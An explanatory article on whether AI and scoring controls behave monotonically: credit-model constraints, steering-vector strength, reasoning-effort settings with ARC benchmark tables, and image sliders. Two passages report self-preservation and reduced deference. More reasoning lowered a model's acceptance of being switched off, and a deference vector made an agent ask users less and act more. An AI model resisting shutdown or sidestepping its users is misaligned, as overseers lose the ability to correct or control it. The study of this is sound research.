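They got better results by constraining the group variable itself. In a model that ranks school projects for donors, they required that a higher poverty level never lower a project's score. When the model used two inputs, the largest gap in selection rates that favoured richer schools fell from 0.70 percentage points to 0.02. With all 28 inputs, it fell only from 0.75 to 0.26. An American lender generally cannot do the same for race or sex, because Regulation B bars it from using them in scoring.

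The gap between the tenants may not break federal lending law either. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover rules that harm a group only through their effects. Under the CFPB commentary, a neutral factor such as reported rent is unlawful only if the lender intentionally designs or applies it as a proxy to help or harm a protected group. According to Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), claims based on effects remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and the rule leaves state laws unchanged. Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026) reports that two organisations sued in October 2026 to overturn the change, so the law could change again.

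People can also disagree about which direction is fair. Chen and Ye required high blood pressure and diabetes to count for more than smoking in heart failure patients, but they assert this order without arguing for it, and a cardiologist might dispute it. Many lenders would require that a longer credit history never lower a score. This rule protects people who have had credit for years, but it does not help recent immigrants or young adults, who cannot have a long history however reliable they are.

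Income is harder still, because two of Wang and Gupta's principles conflict. If higher income is a merit, raising it should never lower a score, but under their principle of favouring the less fortunate, raising it should never increase the score either. A model can satisfy both constraints only by ignoring income.

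## Steering strength in language models

Engineers can make a language model's answers more cheerful by adding a steering vector to its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They multiply the vector by a steering strength, written α. Raising α often makes the answers more cheerful on average, up to a point, but it can make the answer to a single prompt less cheerful.

### How steering works

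To build the vector, an engineer runs the model on some texts that express joy and some that don't, and records the activations at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean activation on joyful texts − mean activation on other texts

When the model answers a new prompt, the engineer replaces its activations h at that layer with

h + αv

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If joyful texts average (3, 1) and the others (1, 0), then v = (2, 1). Activations of (0, 2) become (2, 3) at α = 1 and (4, 4) at α = 2. A negative α moves the activations away from joy. The model's weights do not change.

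People expect the effect to be monotone because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. If joy is a direction, moving further along it should produce more joyful output. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) states that if steering works well, a plot of the behaviour against the steering strength should rise steadily and steeply.

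The strength α has no natural unit, since doubling v and halving α leaves their product unchanged. Some researchers also rescale v before using it. One study may therefore report a strength of 0.02 and another 200, and the two numbers can't be compared.

### Why a word becomes more likely and then less likely

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) works out the effect of the steering strength α in a simplified language model. Each token (a word or part of a word) and each context belongs to exactly one concept, and a token is more likely after a context that shares its concept. The model has learned these probabilities perfectly. To predict the next token, it gives every token a score, a weighted sum of the activations. It turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

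Because the scores are weighted sums, adding αv changes the score of a token z by α times a fixed amount. Apart from a constant that is the same for every token and cancels out, this amount is

M(z) = average log-probability of z after joyful contexts − average log-probability of z after the other contexts

If p₀(z) is the probability of z without steering, its probability with steering is therefore

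p(z) = p₀(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p₀(z′) exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over all tokens z′. As α increases, the logarithm of p(z) changes at the rate

M(z) − m

where m is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability while its M is above this average and loses it once its M is below. The average keeps rising, because steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M. (It rises at a rate equal to the variance of M, which is never negative.) A token with an intermediate M therefore becomes more likely until the average reaches its M, and less likely from then on. Only the tokens with the highest M rise throughout, and only those with the lowest fall throughout.

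In this example with invented numbers, M is 2 for "ecstatic", 1 for "happy" and 0 for every other word.

| Strength α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | All other words | Both joyful words | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 1.94 |

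The probability of "happy" peaks at a strength of about 2.25, where the average M reaches 1. Beyond that, probability shifts from "happy" to "ecstatic". A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and ties for the highest M are unlikely, so the theory implies that nearly every joyful word eventually becomes less likely as α grows.

Tokens with a higher M reach their peak probability at a higher steering strength. In the simplified model, every joyful token has a higher M than any other token, so as the strength increases, the other tokens start to become less likely while the joyful ones are still becoming more likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that this creates a useful range of strengths, in which the output favours joy but is not yet concentrated on a few words.

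### Why the concept as a whole keeps rising

The two joyful words together become more likely at every step in the table, even though "happy" falls after its peak. If P is the total probability of the joyful words, it changes at the rate

P × (1 − P) × (average M of joyful words − average M of other words)

Each average is weighted by the current probabilities. The last factor is always positive here, so P, the probability of the target concept, always rises with the steering strength α. The product P(1 − P) is small when P is near 0 or 1 and largest at P = 1/2, which gives the curve its S-shape. In the example, P rises at a rate of 0.10 at α = 0, 0.35 at α = 2 and less than 0.01 at α = 5. The probability of a particular word usually isn't monotone in α.

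Other concepts, like single words, can rise and then fall in probability. Only the differences between values of M affect the probabilities, so subtracting 1 from each value leaves the table unchanged. The three columns could then describe joyful words (M = 1), neutral words (M = 0) and sad words (M = −1) after a sad prompt. As the engineer steers from sadness towards joy, the probability of neutral words rises from 0.09 to 0.32 and then falls almost to zero. According to the theorem, the probability of such a concept tends to zero at both extremes of α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that it returns to its unsteered value, which contradicts their own formula.

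### How steering affects prediction

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p for the tokens that actually come next. A perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss, so any change to its probabilities can only increase it. Near the minimum the curve is flat, and for small α the increase is approximately

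½ × α² × (variance of M)

averaged over contexts. In the joy example, the variance is 0.118. The loss rises by 0.0006 at α = 0.1 and by 0.0025 at α = 0.2, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the damage. The approximation fails for larger strengths. At α = 2 it gives 0.24, but the true increase is 0.53.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance, but this conclusion assumes perfect training. If a model's probabilities are slightly wrong, a small push in the right direction could reduce the loss. In their experiments, though, the loss rose in every model as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction.

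### Tests on real models

The researchers tested the theory on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to a version of Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered the models towards twelve traits and topics, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. For each, they generated 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 that expressed its opposite or came from an empty prompt.

To test the prediction about single tokens, the researchers traced the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most likely at an extreme strength of 200, starting from zero strength. Most rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. The pattern also appeared when the researchers built the vector from only ten texts of each kind. But the most likely tokens at extreme strengths generally had the most extreme M only when the steering was applied at the last layer. The simplified model therefore explains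 the shape of the curves better than it predicts which token will become most likely.

For whole concepts, they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked another language model whether the concept was present. Most of the curves in the main results were S-shaped. Across further models, concepts and layers, the prediction was, in their own assessment, more often true than false. The exceptions had several causes:

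- Steering at early layers worked less well, and the words it favoured often had little to do with the concept.
- Abstract concepts such as lying gave less regular curves than joy did.
- At some strengths, the most likely token was a full stop or a dash, and the answers degenerated into punctuation.
- When they steered a small Gemma model towards evil, the measured presence of evil rose, dipped and rose again. The judging model had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. More precise instructions to the judge greatly reduced the early rise.

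The judge's original instructions also make the S-shaped curves look better than they are. A single related word was enough for a positive verdict, even if the sentence made no sense, so an answer that repeated "murderous" fifty times would have counted as a success.

At very large strengths, the model's output no longer depends on the prompt. Transformers, the networks behind these models, repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size. Suppose two prompts produce activations of (3, 0) and (0, 3), and v is (1, 1). Without steering, these rescale to (1, 0) and (0, 1) at length 1. At α = 100, they become (103, 100) and (100, 103), which rescale to the nearly identical (0.72, 0.70) and (0.70, 0.72). As α grows further, only the direction of v remains. The later layers can't restore the difference, because they also work on rescaled activations and can add only a limited amount. The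 loss therefore levels off at a high value in real models, whereas it grows without limit in the simplified model, which has no rescaling.

### Prompts that respond in reverse

Unlike in the simplified model, steering a real model doesn't make the target concept more likely after every context. Tan and colleagues tested 40 sets of multiple-choice questions on two chat models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion. Each set covers one trait. For example, a question about short-sightedness offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. At seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, they measured the raw score of the answer that shows the trait minus the raw score of the other answer.

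For each question, they fitted a straight line to the seven results. If the slope was negative, steering towards the trait made the model less likely to choose the matching answer, and they called the question anti-steerable. In several of the sets, nearly half the questions were anti-steerable.

A negative slope proves that the response to that question is not monotone in the expected direction, because results that never fall can't produce a falling line. Violations can also occur when the slope is positive. For example, results of −3, −2, −1, 0, 2, 1 and 3 have a positive slope, but the score drops between the fifth strength and the sixth. The share of questions with a violation is therefore at least as large as the share that are anti-steerable.

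Answer labels explain part of this variation. Some vectors worked much better when the matching answer was labelled A than when it was labelled B, or the other way round, even though the researchers had balanced the labels in the training data. Suppose each unit of a vector's strength moves the score gap by 1 towards the short-sighted answer and by 1.5 towards whichever answer is labelled A. The gap in favour of the short-sighted answer then grows by 2.5 when that answer is A and shrinks by 0.5 when it is B. If each label is equally common, the average effect is an increase of 1, but the gap shrinks on half the questions. Labels accounted for much of the variation in some sets and little in others, so there must be other causes too.

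The simplified model misses the problem because its raw scores are weighted sums of the activations, so steering changes the gap between A and B by the same amount for every question. If the answer that matches the trait is A in half the questions and B in the other half, steering such a model can never move all of its answers towards the trait. In a real model, the later layers have to turn a push towards short-sightedness into a push towards the matching letter for each question, and they can fail to do this.

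A master's thesis by Braun (2025), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives more precise figures for Llama 2. Braun built vectors for 36 of these traits and compared the model's answers at strengths 0 and 1 on 500 test questions per trait. On average across the traits, steering moved the scores in the intended direction, but it moved them the opposite way on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% for the most reliable trait to 50% for the least reliable.

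Not all of these reversals change the model's answer. If the score gap falls from 4 to 3, the probability of the matching answer falls from 98% to 95%, counting only the two options. But a user who raised the strength to make the trait more likely would have made it less likely.

Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training examples, some with added instructions or sample answers. None was clearly better, and with each, a large share of questions still moved the wrong way. Each training question gives its own difference between the activations for the two answers, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Differences of (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1) average to (2, 0), which is close to both, but (1, 2) and (1, −2) average to (1, 0), which is close to neither. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals for traits whose differences pointed in similar directions. An engineer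 can therefore check how well the differences agree before using a vector, although this indicates only how reliable the vector will be across many questions, not which questions will reverse.

Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier on multiple-choice questions, so the exact shares may not apply to current models or longer answers.

### Three response curves in a larger model

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tested a newer and larger model, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, as an agent that could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user a question. Yap steered it towards five traits in 50 scenarios and counted its actions. The steering vectors came from linear classifiers trained to recognise each trait in the model's activations, not from differences of averages.

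The table shows average counts per scenario for two of the vectors. "Actions" are all tool calls other than questions to the user.

| Strength | Autonomy: questions | Autonomy: actions | Autonomy: runs without any tool call | Tool use: actions | Tool use: runs without any tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.72 | 52% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% | 1.48 | 58% |
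| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% | 4.00 | 26% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |

Yap describes the response to the autonomy vector as an upside-down U. The model acts more as the strength rises to 2 or 3, then stops using tools at 5. It also asks more questions at first, when a more autonomous model should ask fewer, but with only 50 scenarios this could easily be chance.

The tool-use vector shows what Yap calls a phase transition, in which moderate strengths make the model worse before a higher strength produces a new kind of behaviour. At strength 3, 88% of the model's tool calls were web searches. Whether the response is monotone depends on the measure. The average number of actions rises at every step, but the share of runs without any tool call rises from 38% to 58% at strength 2 before falling to 26%.

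The vectors for persistence and willingness to take risks showed a third pattern. As their strength rose, the model asked fewer questions but did not start acting. The classifier behind the risk vector was about as accurate as the one behind the tool-use vector, so a direction that identifies a trait well may still fail to produce it.

The deference vector made the model ask the user less and act more, with questions falling from 1.04 to 0.38 per scenario at strength 2. Yap groups it with autonomy because its effect rises and then collapses. If asking the user is a sign of deference, steering towards deference made the model less deferential on average. But the number of questions may be a poor measure, since a deferential agent might also carry out its instructions literally without asking anything. Either way, someone who relied on the vector's name would have expected the wrong behaviour.

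Each curve has only three to five points above zero, and all of them come from one model and one researcher. They are still a useful warning, because the same procedure produced such different curves for the five vectors.

### Monotone until collapse

One study of smaller models found more favourable results. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters towards emotions such as calm, hostility and desperation. Jeong reports a monotone response to steering strength, with a point where the behaviour flips, a range that works best and a point where the text collapses.

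The clearest example is GPT-2, steered from aggression towards calm. When the steering strength rose from 0.01 to 0.02, a separate emotion classifier's probability of anger in the text fell from 0.945 to 0.041, and its probability of joy rose from 0.001 to 0.527. Nearly all the change happened in this one step, so an engineer who tested only 0.005 and 0.01 might have concluded that the steering vector didn't work.

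The claim of monotonicity is brief and rests on sweeps of only five strengths, which could miss a dip between two of them. Across all the models, the classifier detected a shift in the expected direction in 37 of 40 comparisons. This is much better than the multiple-choice results, but the comparisons covered a few chosen scenarios rather than hundreds of different prompts for each trait.

Stronger steering affected the text differently in each model. Jeong measured perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict. When the strength increased from 0.005 to 0.05, perplexity rose from 30 to 52 for GPT-2, whose text stayed coherent. For the untuned version of Llama 3.2, it rose from 15 to 1,870, and the text became incoherent. A small Gemma 3 model repeated single words such as "contentment", and its perplexity fell because the repetition was so predictable. An engineer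 who judged quality only by low perplexity would have accepted this output.

The S-shaped curves of Taimeskhanov and colleagues are compatible with these collapses because words related to joy can keep getting more common after the answers have stopped making sense. Suppose the share of coherent answers at strengths 0, 2, 3 and 5 is 100%, 95%, 70% and 5%. If coherence is independent of the presence of joy, we can multiply these shares by the probabilities of joy in the earlier table (0.10, 0.57, 0.87 and 0.996) to get the probability that an answer is both joyful and coherent. The results are 0.10, 0.54, 0.61 and 0.05, which rise and then fall even though the probability of joy is monotone in α.

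### Why single prompts are hard to predict

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that better vectors won't fully remove the differences between prompts. Each prompt has an ideal direction, from its current activations to ones that would give a fluent answer expressing the concept. A steering vector averages over many prompts, so it usually points somewhat away from the ideal direction for any one of them. The researchers divide the steering vector into a part along the ideal direction and a part at right angles to it.

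The sideways part contains traces of the target concept and of other concepts. It makes the target concept appear sooner if the target's traces dominate, and delays or suppresses it if the others do. The helpful and harmful sideways directions form sectors of a cylinder around the ideal direction, which gives the hypothesis its name.

According to Gao and colleagues, we can predict the size of a steering vector's sideways part but not its effect. A model has more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference between two sets of activations. In two dimensions, for example, a difference of (1, 1) could be one unit of a concept along (1, 0) plus one unit of another along (0, 1), or a single concept along (1, 1). The sideways part might help in one case and hinder in the other, and we can't tell which case applies from the difference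 alone.

They tested this with 100 concepts on Gemma 2B and Llama 2. When they shrank the sideways part of the vector, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. They then compared pairs of prompts on Gemma. If the ideal direction determined the response, prompts with similar ideal directions should have begun to show the concept at similar strengths, but the correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero.

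A missing correlation is fairly weak evidence for a theory, since a noisy measure of when the concept appears would also hide a correlation. The proof of unpredictability applies only to predictions made from the steering vector and the ideal direction, and running the prompt at several strengths provides more information than that. But the account explains why a vector can have a stable average effect while its effect on individual prompts varies widely. It is also compatible with Braun's results on predicting how reliable a vector is for a whole set of questions.

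### Choosing a strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the strength in two steps. The engineer first raises α until the output clearly degenerates, for example because a few words dominate or the answers stop depending on the prompt, and rules out that strength and anything higher. The engineer then picks, from the remaining range, the strength that brings out the concept most without increasing the prediction loss beyond a chosen limit. The other studies suggest reading some of the answers as well as scoring them, and using small steps, since GPT-2 changed completely between 0.01 and 0.02.

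The resulting range applies only to the combination the engineer tested. At strength 3 in Yap's experiments, the autonomy vector still worked, but the deference vector, applied the same way, stopped all tool use. The effect also depends on where the engineer adds the vector. At strength 2, the autonomy vector raised the number of actions per scenario from 0.30 to 2.10 when Yap applied it to the prompt and the answer, but only to 0.32 when he applied it to the answer alone.

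A steering vector's effect can also change with the prompt. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, and found that vectors that had worked well usually still worked, but less strongly on average. They transferred worst to prompts that changed the unsteered model's behaviour. This is a serious drawback because people often use steering to get behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

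Within a calibrated range, a user can reasonably expect a higher strength to produce more of the trait on average, over prompts similar to those used for calibration. If a strength of 2 raised the share of cheerful answers from 10% to 57% in testing, it will probably produce a similar share in use. But the user can't assume that a particular answer will be more cheerful than it would be without steering, or that a strength of 4 would work better than 2. The only reliable way to check the effect on a single prompt is to run it several times at each strength and compare the results.

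## Reasoning effort and other settings offered to users

Few people who use language models adjust a steering vector, but many choose a reasoning effort, with labels such as low, high and max. Most current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a higher effort should make them reason for longer. OpenAI says that max gives GPT-5.6 more time than xhigh, the next level down, to explore alternatives, run checks and revise. A higher setting is therefore meant to produce more reasoning, which is not the same as the better answers that users want.

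### What a higher setting changes

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests models on unfamiliar puzzles, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. It used two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to the games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The scores and total costs come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

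| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, going from no reasoning to low effort halved the score, and each further increase in effort raised it. ARC Prize does not explain the drop. In the Provider Adapter harness, high effort scored 1.3 to 1.5 points better than the two levels above it, but with one score per level, that gap could easily be chance.

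More surprisingly, the total cost in the Provider Adapter harness fell with each higher setting, even though higher settings should make the model think more. This is probably because a model that thinks longer about each move needs fewer moves. Only long tasks allow that saving. More reasoning on a single question usually just costs more, because there are no later moves to save.

Switching harness could also change Astra's score more than changing the effort level. With no reasoning effort, switching harness raised the score by 61.5 points, while the largest gap between any two effort levels within a harness was 45.2. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* similarly reports that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing long conversations roughly tripled its score at max effort, with fewer output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's results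 for Astra also show that settings other than effort can have a large effect.

More often, scores rise with thinking time and then level off, a pattern that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls typical. For example, ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 74.8% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at low effort, 87.5% at medium, and 87.0% at both high and xhigh. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, it scored 27.6%, 61.3%, 65.1% and 67.1% at the same four settings.

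Summary tables can obscure how scores change with reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *Results* gives each model one score per benchmark. Grok 4.6's scores of 87.5% and 67.1% come from medium and xhigh effort respectively, so no single setting produced both.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern they call inverse scaling. They tested nine models and varied reasoning length in two ways.

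One way to vary the length of the reasoning was to ask for more or less of it. The prompts combined phrases such as "think harder" with a limit on reasoning tokens, and OpenAI's models used their built-in low, medium and high settings. Larger budgets produced longer reasoning, but the correlation was modest. The other way was to let the model choose the length, sample five answers to each question and compare the shorter ones with the longer ones. Only the first method tests a setting. In the second, if longer answers are more often wrong, the model may have written more because that attempt was already going badly.

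Their simplest task describes two items, such as an apple and an orange, inserts up to five irrelevant statements, and asks how many fruits there are, and the answer is always 2.

| Irrelevant material | Model | Longer reasoning on request | Longer answers, no request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% | Similar fall |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek R1 | No comparable fall | Fell from 70% to 30% with five statements |
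| Computer code | Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Smaller fall |
| Computer code | OpenAI o3 | Rose | Mixed |

This may happen because the models, in their written reasoning, often considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant material and tried to use it. Familiar wording also misled them. One question mentions a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The models applied the mathematics of the birthday paradox, although the answer is 1. On questions of this kind, o3 did better when the researchers added more distractions, apparently because these disguised the paradox.

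Another task was to predict the grades of 500 students from their habits. Hours of study correlated with the true grades at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Qwen3-32B improved with longer reasoning on the same task. Adding a few examples of students with their grades to the prompt largely fixed the problem.

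On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose as the reasoning budget increased to a moderate level, then fell and recovered as the budget grew further. Testing only the smallest and largest budgets would not have revealed the dip.

These results show that more reasoning can do harm, but not that it often does. Gema and colleagues designed or chose the tasks to provoke failures, and the models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests. Part of the effect could also come from the wording of the prompts, because "Ultrathink", the strongest of the phrases, may suggest that a trivial question is hard.

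A higher reasoning budget can change more than accuracy. Gema and colleagues also asked the models whether they objected to being switched off. As reasoning increased, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and stayed at 71–72% for DeepSeek R1. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend. These are questionnaire answers, not actions, but a user who raises the effort for help with a hard problem has not asked for any such change.

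Training can reduce inverse scaling. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that longer reasoning made an untrained audio model's accuracy collapse and gave no clear benefit to one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. When the training also rewarded the reasoning itself, accuracy rose to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for needless reasoning raised the peak to 77.1%, reached at 35 to 40 tokens. Even this improved model had a best length, so a setting that kept adding tokens would eventually exceed it.

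All nine models in the 2025 experiments are now old. Astra scored lower on the ARC puzzles at low effort than at no effort, which shows that reversals still occur in newer models. But the puzzles are a different kind of task, so this result doesn't show whether irrelevant material still misleads newer models.

### Losses behind a better average

A setting can worsen results on some tasks even when the total score improves. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks once at each of two effort levels.

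| | Solved at high effort | Not solved at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at low effort | 56 | 4 |
| Not solved at low effort | 10 | 30 |

A model solves 60 tasks at low effort and 66 at high effort. At high effort, it solves ten tasks that it failed at low effort but fails four that it had solved, which can't be seen from the two totals alone.

ARC Prize's published task-by-task results make it possible to count such changes in real models. These are the counts for Grok 4.6 on the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

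| Change in effort | Tasks solved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to medium | 38 to 73 | 37 | 2 |
| Medium to high | 73 to 76 | 11 | 8 |
| High to xhigh | 76 to 76 | 9 | 9 |

The total never falls, but 18 of the 120 tasks go from solved to unsolved at some step. The total appears unchanged at the last step, although the result changed on 18 tasks. In ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), moving from high to max effort on the same tasks gained eight solved tasks and lost three.

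### Separating reversals from chance

These counts don't prove that a higher setting made any particular task harder. Results vary from run to run, so proving that would require comparing the probability of solving the task at each setting.

The table of 100 invented tasks could come from two very different models. In one, the results are fixed: high effort always solves the ten gained tasks and always fails the four lost ones. The other always solves 46 tasks, never solves 26, and solves each of the remaining 28 with a probability of 1/2 at low effort and 5/7 at high effort. The expected results for those 28 tasks are

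gained: 28 × 1/2 × 5/7 = 10

lost: 28 × 1/2 × 2/7 = 4

The second model produces the same table on average, yet high effort never makes any of its tasks harder.

Repeating the whole comparison distinguishes fixed results from varying ones. With fixed results, the same four tasks fail at high effort every time. In the model with varying results, a task lost once has only a 1 in 7 chance of being lost again in the next pair of runs, and other tasks are lost instead.

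A useful test therefore runs every task many times at both low and high effort, with the same model version, prompt, tools and harness. Comparing each task with itself removes the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks, and alternating the settings prevents a change in the service from affecting only one of them. Suppose a task succeeds in 18 of 20 runs at low effort and 9 of 20 at high effort. If effort made no difference, chance would produce a drop this large less than 0.3% of the time. Testing 100 tasks would then produce at most about 0.3 such false alarms on average, so high effort very probably lowers the success rate on this task.

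Small drops take many more runs to detect. If the true probability falls from 60% to 50%, a tester needs nearly 400 runs at each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% threshold. Few people would do that many runs for a single task. A method that needs fewer runs per task is to use half the runs to pick out the tasks that seem to get worse, and the other half to measure the average change across them. The second half is essential because the tester picked those tasks partly for their bad luck in the first half. If the tasks still do worse on average, at least some of the reversals are real, though the tester can't tell which.

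One run per setting is weak evidence even for the claim that high effort helps on average. If effort made no difference, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as ten to four would occur about 18% of the time. Grok's split of 37 gains to two losses between low and medium effort, however, is far too uneven to be due to chance.

Per-case monotonicity is much harder to check in language models, because their output varies between runs. The random tests of credit models described earlier didn't need repeated runs, because a fixed credit model always gives the same record the same score.

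### Sliders for images

Sliders in image generators are easier to test. A user moves a slider to make a face older or a photograph brighter, and people or software can compare the picture at each position with the one before. If the generator uses the same random seed each time, a reversal between two positions cannot be due to a change of seed.

*FlowSlider* (2026) measures a slider's monotonicity as the share of steps on which neither of two quantities falls: how well the picture matches a description of the intended result, and how far it has moved from the original. If the match scores at five slider positions are 0.20, 0.24, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.30, and the distance always grows, three of the four steps pass and the slider scores 0.75.

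This score treats a tiny dip the same as a large one, and a slider that does nothing would score a perfect 1, because equal values pass. The score also doesn't depend on which part of the picture changes. If an age slider gradually replaces the background as well, the distance from the original still grows, as the test requires.

*SliderEdit++* (2026) instead uses models that can interpret images as its judges because, according to the paper, the usual match scores often miss small differences. The judges decide which of two neighbouring pictures shows the stronger edit, and the score is how often they agree with the slider's order. The paper also scores smoothness separately and multiplies that score by the overall strength of the edit, so that a slider with no visible effect can't score well.

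Moving a slider often changes other attributes besides the intended one. *SliderEdit* (2025) lists this entanglement among the weaknesses of earlier sliders. To measure it, *SliderEdit++* moves one slider, keeps the others fixed and checks whether each picture still matches the descriptions of the attributes that should not have changed. *VIBE* (2026), which used sliders to make training data for an image editor, set fixed limits to reject unwanted changes. For example, a slider for surprise could not change a person's apparent gender or shift their estimated age by more than three years.

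*Measured Sliders* (2026) builds both requirements into training. It learns controls for brightness, saturation, warmth, contrast and tint from measurements of the finished image, rewarding the intended change and penalising changes in other properties. It then calibrates the sliders so that each unit corresponds to a comparable amount of measured change. This is possible because software can measure brightness in any picture. Reasoning effort has no such unit, because no measurement of a single answer shows how much better it is than the answer a lower setting would have given.
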